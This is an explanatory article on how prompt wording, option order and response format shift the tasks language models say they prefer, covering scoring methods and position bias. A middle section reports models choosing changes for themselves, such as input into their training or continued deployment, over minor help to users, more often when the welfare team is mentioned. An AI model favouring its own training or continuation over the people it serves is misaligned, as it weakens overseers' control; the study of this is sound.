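# How wording, option order and response format change the activities language models choose

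## How a language model's activity preferences are measured

In research on language models, an activity preference is a model's tendency to choose one task or pastime over another. Developers and academic researchers measure these preferences to predict how models will behave, and because some of them think a model's choices may bear on its welfare, if it has any. The term "preference" does not imply that a model has feelings or consciousness.

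In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 in several ways. They showed it descriptions of two pieces of professional work and told it to name the one it would prefer, A or B, and then begin. They told it to write about anything it wanted. They also gave it a computer with a terminal and web access, told it that it had some free time, and recorded what it did, which was to read astronomy news. The choice between two jobs produces a single letter, the writing prompt an essay, and the free time a log of commands and web pages.

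Each of these methods is a reasonable way to find out what a model does when it can choose for itself, but they may give different results. A model may rank tax work above property valuation yet never choose either unless someone mentions them.

### Sampling

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and at 1.0 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues ran all their models at 1.0. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.7, it will choose A about seven times in ten at that setting. At 0 it would choose A every time, which would make a mild preference look like an absolute one.

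This run-to-run variation limits how small an effect of wording a researcher can detect. If a model has no preference between tasks A and B and is asked to choose 30 times, chance alone will usually put the share of A answers between 32 and 68 percent. Thirty answers to a reworded question vary just as much, so the two shares can differ by 25 points even if the rewording had no effect. With 100 answers to each version, the margin is still about 14 points.

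Researchers repeat their questions, pool many pairs of options, or do both. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) sent each model three almost identical invitations to talk about whatever it liked, 100 times each. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) took every measurement five times, which made it possible to separate variation between repeats from variation between ways of asking.

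### Formats

The most common format is the pairwise forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options in the prompt. The answer is easy to score, and every model gets the same question. But the format yields a choice even when the model would have declined both options, and it limits the model to options the researcher selected in advance.

Some tests offer a longer menu of three or more options. Tagliabue and Dung built a virtual house with four rooms, each holding 20 short letters of one kind: topics the model had raised in reply to the open invitations, coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism and belittling remarks. The model first toured all four rooms to learn the alternatives, and could then move about and read letters as it chose. The program shuffled the rooms between sessions and the letters within each room so that their order would not decide the outcome. In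 later runs, the researchers attached costs and rewards to the rooms.

An open invitation lists no options, so there is no order or label to influence the choice. Scoring is harder, because someone has to decide what each essay is about, and with hundreds of essays another model usually does this. Tagliabue and Dung had Claude 3.5 Haiku extract five keywords from each reply, and Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label the essays by theme and tone. Free writing also gives little evidence of dislikes. If a model never writes about real estate, it may be avoiding the subject or may just have thousands of others to choose from.

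In any of these formats, the experiment can end with the choice or have the model go on to do what it picked. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in what they do when the choice has consequences. Wang and colleagues describe their experiments as measuring revealed preferences because the model must carry out the task it selects. This consequence is slight, since the model only has to produce text, and a model without a separate reasoning stage writes its A or B before it has done any of the work. Their forced-choice experiments cannot show whether having to do the task changes the choice, because all of them require it.

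Hung uses the term "instrument" for a way of eliciting a preference. Here the term covers the whole procedure, from the prompt format to the rule that turns answers into scores, so two studies that both use forced choice may still use different instruments.

### From choices to scores

A set of pairwise choices is hard to read as it stands. The Bradley-Terry model condenses it into one score per option. If option A has score *a* and option B has score *b*, then

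P(A chosen over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A computer searches for the scores that best reproduce the choices a model actually made. Multiplying each score by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts it on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a lead of D points means

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When two activities have equal scores, the model should choose each one 50 percent of the time. A 200-point lead raises the higher-scoring activity's expected share to 76 percent, a 400-point lead to 91 percent (odds of 10 to 1), and a 600-point lead to about 97 percent (odds of about 32 to 1).

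These formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every option changes no prediction. A negative score therefore has no meaning until researchers define zero. In most studies, zero is roughly the average score of the options on the list, so a negative score means only that a task is less popular than the average option.

Wang and colleagues include a term in their fit for position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. This lets them estimate the effect of position separately from the effect of content. Without the term, a strong habit of answering A would distort the scores, and several of the language models they study have large position biases.

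Giving each option a single score also requires that the choices can form a ranking. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Wang and colleagues measure incoherence as the share of triplets that form such intransitive cycles, which would be a quarter for a model that answered by coin flip. They measure the strength of preferences separately, as the average distance of the fitted probabilities from 50 percent.

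Another check is to fit the scores on some choices and predict the rest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this for seven models choosing among outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The scores predicted 94.4 percent of the held-out choices correctly on average. A single ranking can therefore describe a model's answers to one kind of question very well. But the held-out choices came from the same procedure as the rest, so this accuracy is not evidence that a different question would produce the same ranking.

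### The Claude 4 task test

Later studies build on the pairwise test of tasks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 two tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Mazeika and colleagues had already used forced choice in 2025 to compare states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, but the model only had to state which it preferred.

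The tasks came from a synthetic dataset and varied in difficulty (easy, medium or hard), expected impact (positive, neutral or negative), topic, and type, such as factual recall or creative writing. Anthropic added "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", and "opt out" tasks, such as "Do nothing". Over 75 rounds of comparison, a task gained Elo points when the model chose it and lost points when the model chose the other task.

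Pairwise scores have no zero point, so Anthropic used the average rating of the opt-out tasks as a neutral baseline. The model would generally do nothing rather than take a task rated below this baseline, which is a stronger finding than a low rank alone. This assumes that "Do nothing" works as a neutral option for a model whose training rewards it for being helpful. Anthropic also warned that its training and the context of use influence many of the behaviors it recorded.

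Anthropic later used a larger version of the test on Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. It had 3,600 tasks, of which 3,170 followed patterns in real usage and 430 were more unusual, such as harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore topics of its own choosing. Anthropic ran 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which matches entrants with similar records, instead of comparing all of the almost 6.5 million possible pairs. With one match per task per round, the tournament takes 90,000 comparisons. In the standard prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was "entirely up to you" which task to complete.

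In a related experiment on whether models would trade helpfulness for changes to their own situation, Anthropic also reported a flip rate. It gave the model each choice 30 times, varying the wording and option order, and counted the answers that differed from the model's majority answer. With two options, the rate can range from 0 to 50 percent. Because wording, order and random sampling all vary together, a flip rate measures overall consistency and cannot by itself show which of them caused the flips.

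### Twenty models, three choices and two kinds of freedom

Anthropic's tests cover only its own models. Wang and colleagues applied the approach to 20 models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each of their three forced-choice experiments, the model writes the letter of its chosen task on the first line and then performs that task. The letters are assigned to the options at random.

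| Experiment | Options | Comparisons per model | How the prompt puts the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tedium | A shorter and a longer version of one task | 900 | "Pick one task to complete" |
| Questions | Two questions in the style of the website Quora | 900 | "pick the one you'd prefer to answer" |
| Occupational tasks | Two jobs from different economic sectors | 720 | Before assigning a task, "we'd like to know which one you'd prefer" |

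In the tedium experiment, a model chooses between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three task types are tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals, alphabetical sorting) and three are creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). A model that only avoided long answers would pick the shorter version equally often for both kinds. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how often a model picks the shorter version across a range of output lengths, and measure aversion to tedium as the difference between the rates for tedious and creative tasks.

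The researchers selected 180 real questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. They added 20 "leisure" questions based on essays that models had written with complete freedom. For each essay, they had Llama 3.3 70B write a question that might have prompted it. This links the forced choices to the models' free writing. It also means that the leisure questions differ from the others in authorship as well as subject, although the researchers told Llama to use the casual style of real users.

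The occupational tasks come from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, with 20 tasks from each of nine sectors. To save money, the researchers cut off the output at 300 tokens without telling the model. They did not compare every pair of tasks or every pair of questions. They compared the first question in each category only with the first question in every other category, the second only with the second, and so on. Scores for individual questions that were never paired, even indirectly, are therefore hard to compare, while the category averages are more reliable.

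Each model was run 20 times in each of the two unconstrained settings. The essay prompt consisted only of an invitation to write about anything, in any format and style. In the free-time sessions, the model had a fresh Linux environment, a terminal, web search and a way to end the session, with a limit of ten turns. Only the prompt for these sessions mentioned free time, so differences between what models write and what they do with a computer may be partly due to the wording as well as the tools.

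### Why stability matters

A measured preference helps predict a model's behavior only if it holds beyond the question used to measure it. A ranking that reverses when someone rewords the prompt is little help to a developer who wants to know whether a model will neglect dull work. Even consistent reports can be poor predictors of what a model chooses. In an assessment for Anthropic, Eleos AI Research, an independent organization that studies AI welfare, found that Claude Mythos Preview was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred, but that among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted its choices.

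Developers also act on these measurements. In August 2025 Anthropic let two Claude models end abusive conversations, and its *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) cites the aversion to harmful tasks in its preference tests among the reasons. The decision rested on more than the wording of one test, since Anthropic had also seen signs of apparent distress with real users and a tendency to end harmful conversations with simulated users. Other decisions may rest on less evidence. Hung points to Anthropic's November 2025 promise to interview every model about its retirement beforehand and publish the answers. The phrasing of the questions can influence answers in such an interview.

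Tagliabue and Dung also argue that if a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not, this is evidence that the model responds to the meaning. Any reading of its answers as reports about welfare has to assume that it does. The argument applies to paraphrases, which reword a question without changing what it asks, but not to framings, which change the purpose, audience or criterion of the choice. A model that picks one task as the most enjoyable and another as the most helpful has answered two different questions, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that its preferences are unstable.

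## Rewording the question

"Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?" are paraphrases. A model with a settled preference should answer both the same way, so a different answer points to a flaw in the measurement. "Which option would be most helpful?" is a framing, because it asks for a judgment about usefulness, and a different answer to it may be correct. Many rewordings fall between the two, because changing one aspect of a sentence tends to change others.

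### Six prompts for the same tasks

For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the most extensive test of how wording affects task choices. It held a 50-round tournament of 3,600 tasks, in which the model had to complete the tasks it picked, and compared the scores with those from five other prompts.

| Prompt | Difference from the standard prompt |
|---|---|
| Casual | Informal wording, and the model does not have to do the task it picks |
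| Shared queue | Other agents will complete the leftover tasks |
| Most enjoyable | The model should complete the task that seems most enjoyable |
| Most engaging | The model should complete the task that seems most engaging |
| Most helpful | The model should complete the task that seems most helpful |

None of the five is a pure paraphrase. Even the casual version changes the consequences of the choice as well as the tone.

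Task scores under the different wordings correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.89, except for those under the "most helpful" prompt. The correlations for the casual prompt, which removed the obligation to do the chosen task, were within this range, so removing the obligation did not overturn the ranking. The "most helpful" scores correlated at only 0.48 with the scores for what the model preferred.

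The square of a correlation is the shared variance, the fraction of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other set would reproduce. A more concrete measure is the probability that two randomly chosen tasks come in the same order under both prompts. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

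| Correlation | Shared variance | Pairs of tasks in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 79% | 85% |
| 0.73 | 53% | 76% |
| 0.48 | 23% | 66% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |

So even between the two most similar prompts, about 15 in 100 pairs of tasks would switch order, though many of these pairs would have nearly equal scores. With "most helpful", about a third would switch.

Some of this disagreement is due to chance. Each task was in 50 comparisons, so its score has a standard error of at least about 49 Elo points. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 150 points, two runs of the same prompt would correlate at only about 0.90, and a correlation of 0.89 between two prompts would be no evidence of a wording effect. If the standard deviation were 300 points, they would correlate at about 0.97. Anthropic did not report a second run of the standard prompt, which would have shown how closely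 scores match when the wording stays the same.

The mix of tasks, by contrast, raises the correlations. The list includes requests for help with sabotage and harassment, which Mythos Preview put at the bottom. Suppose that 5 percent of the tasks are harmful and score three standard deviations below the rest under both prompts. A correlation of 0.60 within each group would then become 0.72 over the whole list. The high correlations may therefore be due in good part to the model's aversion to harm, and its ranking of ordinary work may be less stable than they suggest. Eleos found that stated preferences only weakly predicted choices among harmless tasks, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

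Correlations also miss changes in the strength of preferences. If a new wording halved every lead, the correlation would still be 1, but a task that had won 91 percent of its comparisons with another task would now win 76 percent.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's preferences are relatively robust to rewording but differ from its judgments of what is most helpful. For example, the model chose designing an art experience about an animal's sensory world over designing a cheap water filter, though its published explanation described the filter as more useful.

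The company also used probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents an emotion concept. Under the standard, casual and "most enjoyable" prompts, task scores correlated positively with concepts such as "awestruck" and "infatuated", and negatively with "indifferent" and "resigned". Under "most helpful", the strongest positive correlation was with "desperate" (0.48) and the strongest negative with "bored" (−0.56). This would fit a ranking that puts people in urgent trouble ahead of intellectually rich projects. The difference supports treating "most helpful" as a separate question rather than a noisy version of the standard one.

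Anthropic did not repeat the six-prompt comparison in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) or Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026).

### Typos, translations and unrelated text

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested smaller changes on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with states of the world as the options. They varied capitalization, punctuation and spacing, introduced typos, and translated the questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They also placed the questions after long, unrelated software-engineering logs. Another test, which they call framing, compared paraphrases such as "prefer" and "select".

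For each version, they fitted a score to every outcome and correlated the scores with those from the other versions. They report strong agreement in all these tests. However, their baseline was randomly generated scores, which should correlate at about zero with anything, so a ranking could change a great deal between versions and still agree better than the baseline.

The same method does find a large change when the prompt gives the model a different identity. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model that it was a particular politician before asking the usual questions. The model's scores as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its scores as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. A few words at the start of a prompt can therefore reorder a model's choices almost completely if they change the question's meaning.

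These results are good evidence that spelling and language matter little for choices between outcomes as different as receiving a parrot and saving a child's life. Choices between two office tasks may be closer, in which case a small effect of wording would reverse more of them.

### Low flip rates and large shifts

Anthropic's other wording test on Mythos Preview used choices of that closer kind, between changes to the model's own situation and benefits to other people. In interviews, the model had suggested changes it would like Anthropic to make, such as giving it some input into its training. Anthropic wrote a scenario for each suggestion and rephrased it six times. The other option in each choice was a scenario in which the model helps someone or refuses a harmful request. Anthropic wrote these at three levels of importance and rephrased each one five times. At the lowest level, helping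 meant saving a user several hours, and refusing meant declining to write something like an insulting message. The model only had to state which situation it would prefer.

Mythos Preview had a flip rate of 8 percent across 30 versions of each choice with different wording and option order. Every model tested had a flip rate below 24 percent, and the more recent ones were the most consistent.

Anthropic then changed the framing. The neutral version contained only the question of which situation the model would prefer. Another version opened with a statement that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. A further version added a note that models may undervalue their own welfare because of training. Each model chose the welfare change over a minor act of help more often at each step.

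| Model | Neutral | Welfare team | Note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The system card gives two different figures for Mythos Preview on the welfare-team version. One passage gives 83 percent, while another gives 91 percent and lists 83 percent for the note about training. The first passage is almost certainly right, because it compares the 83 percent with the other two models' welfare-team figures of 80 and 45 percent.

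On the Elo scale, Mythos Preview's shares correspond to leads of about 63, 275 and 402 points for the welfare change. Mentioning the welfare team increased that lead by roughly 210 points, compared with only about 35 for Sonnet 4.6. These conversions are approximate because each percentage pools many different choices, but they show that models differ in how strongly they respond to the same sentence. The three models rank in the same order in every column, but the wording greatly changes how they compare. Opus 4.6 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 7 percentage points in the neutral version and by 35 when the prompt mentions the welfare team.

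The low flip rate and the large shifts are compatible. The 30 versions of a choice vary how the prompt describes the two situations and which one it lists first, but not who is asking. (Six phrasings of one situation and five of the other make 30 combinations, which would account for the number.) If mentioning a welfare team moves most answers in the same direction, a choice can have a firm majority for helping the user without the mention and a firm majority for the welfare change with it, so the flip rate is low in both cases.

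It is less clear which version comes closest to the model's preference. The neutral version doesn't suggest that the answer matters to anyone. The note about training indicates which way the model's answers are probably wrong, which would count as a leading question in a survey of people. Anthropic uses the welfare-team version as its default and acknowledges that the rates depend on the context as well as the model.

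Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.8 and again found that mentioning the welfare team made the model more likely to pick the welfare change, and that the clause about training increased this further. It argued that comparisons between models, or between different welfare changes, are more informative than the absolute rates. However, comparisons between welfare changes can also depend on the prompt. When Anthropic removed its own name and the welfare team from the prompt, Opus 4.8's two highest-ranked changes, which concerned input into training and the deployment of successor models, fell to ninth and twelfth place. In its reasoning, the model called them speculative and doubted that they would have any real effect. Other results were more stable, with the ability to end conversations, continued deployment and improvements to memory ranking low under both prompts.

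### Separating wording from chance

Random sampling accounts for an unknown part of the 8 percent flip rate. If a model picks option A with a probability of 92 percent regardless of wording, about 8 percent of its answers will go against its majority through sampling alone. A model whose answer depends only on the wording will have the same flip rate if it picks B for 8 percent of the wordings.

The general relation is simple. Let p_w be the probability of choosing A with wording *w*, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities over all wordings. The variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen wording is then

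p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w

The first term on the right is run-to-run variation, which remains even if the wording never changes. The second is the effect of wording. In the example, both models have a total of 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.074, and so have the same flip rate, which depends only on the total. All of that variation is run-to-run in one model and due to wording in the other.

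A same-wording control would separate the effects of wording and option order from chance variation. The researcher asks one version of the question 30 times and calculates the flip rate as before. If it is 7 percent, compared with 8 percent for the mixed versions, wording and option order contribute little, but if it is 1 percent, they account for most of the flips. A better design repeats every wording, with the options in both orders, and compares the share of answers, p_w, that favor a given option under each wording. These shares will vary somewhat by chance, so with *n* answers per wording the researcher subtracts about p_w(1 − p_w)/n from their variance before attributing the rest to wording. With ten wordings and 30 repeats, this takes 300 answers per choice, ten times as many as Anthropic used.

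Flip rates also depend on how strong a model's preferences are. With the welfare-team prompt, Mythos Preview picked the welfare change over avoiding a minor harm only 12 percent of the time, so the flip rate on these comparisons could not exceed 12 percent, even if every one of those answers went against the majority for its question. A model with no preference would have a flip rate of about 43 percent over 30 answers, even if the wording never affected its answers. The lower rates of newer models may therefore reflect stronger preferences rather than greater resistance to rewording.

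### Fifty ways to ask for a preference

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, estimated the effect of wording separately. They started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it until they had 50 questions. The options were about 200 first names, about 200 invented city names and 200 numbers below 1,000. For each kind of option, they formed 200 pairs and asked all 50 questions about every pair in both orders, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per kind. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and other relatively small models.

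They then divided the variance in win rates into a part due to the wording, a part due to the pair of options, and a remainder. In 12 of 14 combinations of model and option type, the differences between wordings were larger than sampling noise could explain. Wording accounted for as little as 1.3 percent of the variance, for Gemini 3 Flash choosing between cities, and as much as 19.5 percent, for Claude Haiku 4.5 choosing between numbers. In four of the 14 combinations, wording accounted for more of the variance than the pair did.

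The remainder made up 51 to 92 percent of the variance. Blumer and colleagues treat it as noise, but it may include further wording effects. Their analysis measures wording effects that are the same for all pairs, so if a wording favors Emma over Olivia but has no general tendency, its effect ends up in the remainder. They asked each question only once per pair and order, so they could not separate such effects from random sampling.

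The clearest effect came when one of the 50 questions asked which of the two options the model "would put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered with the name that came first in the alphabet. Evidently, the model that wrote the paraphrases used "put first" to mean "prefer", but Gemini interpreted it as an instruction to sort. Researchers who generate paraphrases automatically can change the meaning of a question in this way without noticing.

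Several other questions on the list also change the criterion, asking which option is more fitting, has the greater intrinsic value, or captures the model's imagination. Part of the measured wording effect therefore comes from framing. Framing does not explain all of it, because "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also produced unusual results, although it means almost the same as the original question. Commands of this type strengthened the tendency to pick whichever option came first in the prompt.

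Consistency was a poor guide to which wording to trust. In a related dataset covering all possible pairs, Blumer and colleagues found the ranking that best fitted the answers to each question, then counted the answers that contradicted it. For numbers, the "put first" wording was the most consistent, with only 0.2 percent of answers contradicting the ranking, even though it had stopped measuring preference. For "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", a third of the answers contradicted the ranking.

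The majority vote across all 50 wordings fit a single ranking better than most wordings did alone. For names, 7 percent of the majority choices contradicted the best ranking, compared with 10 to 28 percent for nearly all the individual wordings. This is a good reason to average over many paraphrases, as long as someone has read them first.

The sizes of these effects may be different for activities. A model has little reason to favor one three-digit number over another, so wording can influence that choice more than a choice between tasks, which differ in difficulty, purpose and harm. Choosing between very similar harmless tasks is probably more like choosing between names, but choosing between a request for sabotage and a request for medical advice is not.

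### Changing who benefits or who asks

Rewording can also change the description of the task while keeping the question the same. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did this with 60 tasks, half of them creative and half tedious. Each task appeared in several versions, saying that a user needs the result, a third party will use it, the model does it for its own interest, or no one will read it. The researchers used the forced choice of Wang and colleagues, in which the model names a task and then performs it. They read the probabilities of A and B directly from the model instead of sampling answers, so the results have no run-to-run variation. They always paired two different tasks and asked about each pair in both orders.

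In Bradley-Terry scores fitted for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, helping the user scored 1.57 above helping a third party, 2.82 above benefiting the model itself, and 2.94 above producing a result that no one reads. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the model would choose the one that helps the user about 83, 94 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. The difference between helping the user and producing an unread result equals about 510 Elo points, more than twice the effect of mentioning the welfare team to Mythos Preview.

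This framing effect comes from training. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of the model on invented articles and reports about how people use chatbots. In copies whose documents described users as mostly out to exploit others, the three gaps shrank to 0.15, 0.90 and 1.40. The expected share of choices for the user's version over the third party's fell from 83 to 54 percent, close to indifference. The work in the task descriptions was the same, so the training had changed how much weight the model gave to the person behind them. The pattern was less clear in OLMo, another open model they tested.

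If a study describes some tasks as requests from users and others as exercises, its results would therefore reflect who benefits from each task as well as the activity itself. Real requests nearly always include details about who the help is for or why it is needed. For example, someone might mention a deadline when asking for help debugging a program, or ask for a poem for a friend's birthday.

The tone of a request has a smaller but measurable effect. For recent system cards, Anthropic rewrote 50 of its tasks, changing one property at a time, and compared each version with a fixed set of reference tasks. In Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5, every model shown was most likely to choose a task when the request was slightly warm, and less likely when it was insulting or overly flattering. Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception, as Anthropic found that it shows no aversion to tasks requested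 coldly or contemptuously.

Changing who receives a benefit can also shift one model's overall rate of choosing it while barely changing another's. When Anthropic offered welfare changes to a different running copy of the model instead of the one answering, Mythos 5 chose them 27 percent of the time, up from 19 percent for itself. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 34 to 36 percent. This small average change combines larger changes in opposite directions. In Anthropic's earlier test of Opus 4.8, the model was 36 percentage points more likely to choose the ability to end a conversation for another copy than for itself, but 18 points less likely to let the other copy learn whether its advice had helped.

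## Changing the order and labels of the options

Swapping the two options does not change the meaning of a question, although rewording it can. If a model picks debugging when debugging is listed first and poetry when poetry is listed first, its choice is following the order of the options. Position bias is therefore always a flaw in the measurement. In most prompts the first option is also labelled A, so the measured bias combines a tendency to choose the first option with a tendency to answer "A".

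### Adding position to the Bradley-Terry model

To allow for position bias in a Bradley-Terry model, researchers add a constant, α, to the lead of whichever option comes first. On the Elo scale,

P(first option chosen) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + α)/400))

where D is the first option's lead over the second. A positive α favors the first option and a negative α the second. Between two equally attractive tasks, the odds of choosing the first are 10^(α/400) to 1. The fitting program can tell α apart from the scores if each task appears sometimes first and sometimes second, because the score moves with the task while α stays with the place.

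Wang and colleagues report α for all 20 of their models. This table shows eight of them, in Elo points:

| Model | Questions | Occupational tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 483 | 964 |
| Mistral Large | −244 | 716 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −200 | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −263 | −639 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −284 | 196 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −162 | 34 |
| GPT 5.4 | −62 | −78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −64 | 16 |

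Llama 3.3 70B favors the first of two equally attractive jobs by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1. Sonnet 4.5 favors the second by 639 points, or about 40 to 1. These biases are as large as the preferences being studied, since the most and least popular categories of question are typically a little over 600 points apart.

A model's bias toward the first or second option can reverse from one set of tasks to another, as it does for Mistral Large and Sonnet 4.6. Fourteen of the 20 models favor the second option when choosing questions, while 15 favor the first when choosing jobs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer job descriptions may strengthen the effects of order. But the prompts also differ, because the question prompt asks which option the model prefers after showing both, and the job prompt asks before. Whatever the cause, researchers cannot use a model's bias on one set of tasks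 to correct its results on another.

Models that reason before answering have much smaller biases. Ignoring direction, their biases average 94 points on questions and 101 on occupational tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for models that answer immediately. The gap persists among the 11 models that score 37 or more on the study's capability index, which suggests that capability does not fully explain it, even though the models without reasoning include the weakest ones. Only three of these 11 models do not reason, but they average 385 points on occupational tasks, far more than the average of 71 for the eight that do.

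Asking a model to write out its reasoning may not have the same effect as training it to reason. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios and told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The bias toward the first option grew in three of the four, including Llama 3.1 8B, where it rose from 30 to 456 Elo points. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, a bias of 53 points toward the first option became a bias of 198 points toward the second. The models' preferences between portfolios also became stronger, but the order bias grew by a larger factor in all four.

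### Correcting for order

A common remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model prefers explaining a concept to recommending a product by 200 Elo points and has a bias of 230 points toward the first option. When the explanation comes first, its effective lead is 430 points and it wins about 92 percent of the time. When it comes second, it is 30 points behind and wins 46 percent of the time. The average is 69 percent, lower than the 76 percent that the same preference would produce without position bias.

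Balancing the order has removed the direction of the bias, since neither task benefits from it any longer. But it still understates the preference. A researcher who converted 69 percent back into Elo points would get a lead of about 139 instead of 200. With the same bias of 230 points, other leads give these results:

| True lead | Wins when first | Wins when second | Average | Without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
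| 0 | 79% | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 92% | 46% | 69% | 76% |
| 400 | 97% | 73% | 85% | 91% |
| 600 | 99% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

A larger bias can hide a preference almost completely. With Llama 3.3 70B's bias of 964 points, a task with a 200-point lead would win 50.5 percent of the time on average, which looks like indifference.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same compression toward 50 percent in experiments where models chose between texts written by people and by other models. Across 27 runs, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11 to 92 percent. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

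Some researchers instead keep only the pairs for which the model picks the same option in both orders, but this overcorrects. In the example, the model picks the explanation both times in 42 percent of cases and the recommendation both times in 4 percent, so the explanation accounts for 91 percent of the consistent cases. That corresponds to a lead of 400 points, twice the true one. The lead doubles whatever the size of the bias, because the odds among consistent cases are the product of the odds in each order, and α cancels in that product.

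The accurate correction averages the leads rather than the percentages. A win rate of 92 percent corresponds to a lead of 430 points, and a win rate of 46 percent corresponds to a lead of −30 points. The average of the two leads, 200 points, is the true preference, and half the difference between them, 230 points, is the bias. Buchanan and Foster apply this correction to open-weight models, whose probabilities they can read directly. It is harder to apply to sampled answers, because if a model chooses the first option in all 20 trials, its estimated odds are infinite. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a single α to all the pairs in an experiment.

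Using a single α assumes that the bias is the same for every pair, which is only roughly true. When Buchanan and Foster sorted pairs of portfolios into thirds by difficulty, the average bias differed between thirds by 12 to 157 Elo points, depending on the model. For Qwen3 8B, the choice of pairs even reversed the bias. The model favored the first option by 53 points on a sample designed for statistical efficiency, but the second by about 170 points on random samples from the same grid of portfolios.

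### False preferences and false cycles

If one kind of option comes first more often than another, a model's position bias can look like a preference for that kind of option. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found this problem in Takemoto's earlier study of self-driving car dilemmas. The scenario favoring older people had been "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2". Llama 2 7B tended to choose Case 1, so it appeared to favor saving the elderly. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. After they balanced the order, some models showed no clear preference on several questions.

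Position bias can also produce an intransitive cycle. Suppose that a model always picks the first option, and that a researcher shows it each of three pairs once:

| First option | Second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | Sort a list | Write a poem |
| Sort a list | Translate a letter | Sort a list |
| Translate a letter | Write a poem | Translate a letter |

Suppose a model always picks the first option, and its choices form a cycle: the poem beats sorting, sorting beats translation, and translation beats the poem. If the researcher reverses only the last pair, so that the poem comes before translation, the model's choices form a consistent ranking of poem, sorting, translation. Neither result is evidence of which tasks the model prefers. Two of the eight possible arrangements of the pairs give a cycle, so with random order this model would form cycles in a quarter of all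 triplets, the same rate as a model that chose at random.

Wang and colleagues showed each pair only once and counted cycles in the raw choices. Models with strong position biases therefore tend to have more cycles, which may account for part of the study's finding that more capable models have fewer. They argue that a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from inconsistent preferences. That is reasonable if the concern is whether someone could exploit the model's answers. But a model may have a clear ranking of tasks that position bias hides in a count of raw cycles.

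Such inconsistency also has sources other than position bias. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They used four wordings and both orders, and gave the options random identifiers instead of fixed labels. They checked a condition that any single ranking with independent random noise must meet. If a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time.

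Even when the wording and order stayed the same, the choices violated this condition by more than chance would explain. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should kill, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored picking the old woman over the athlete.

### Position matters most in close choices

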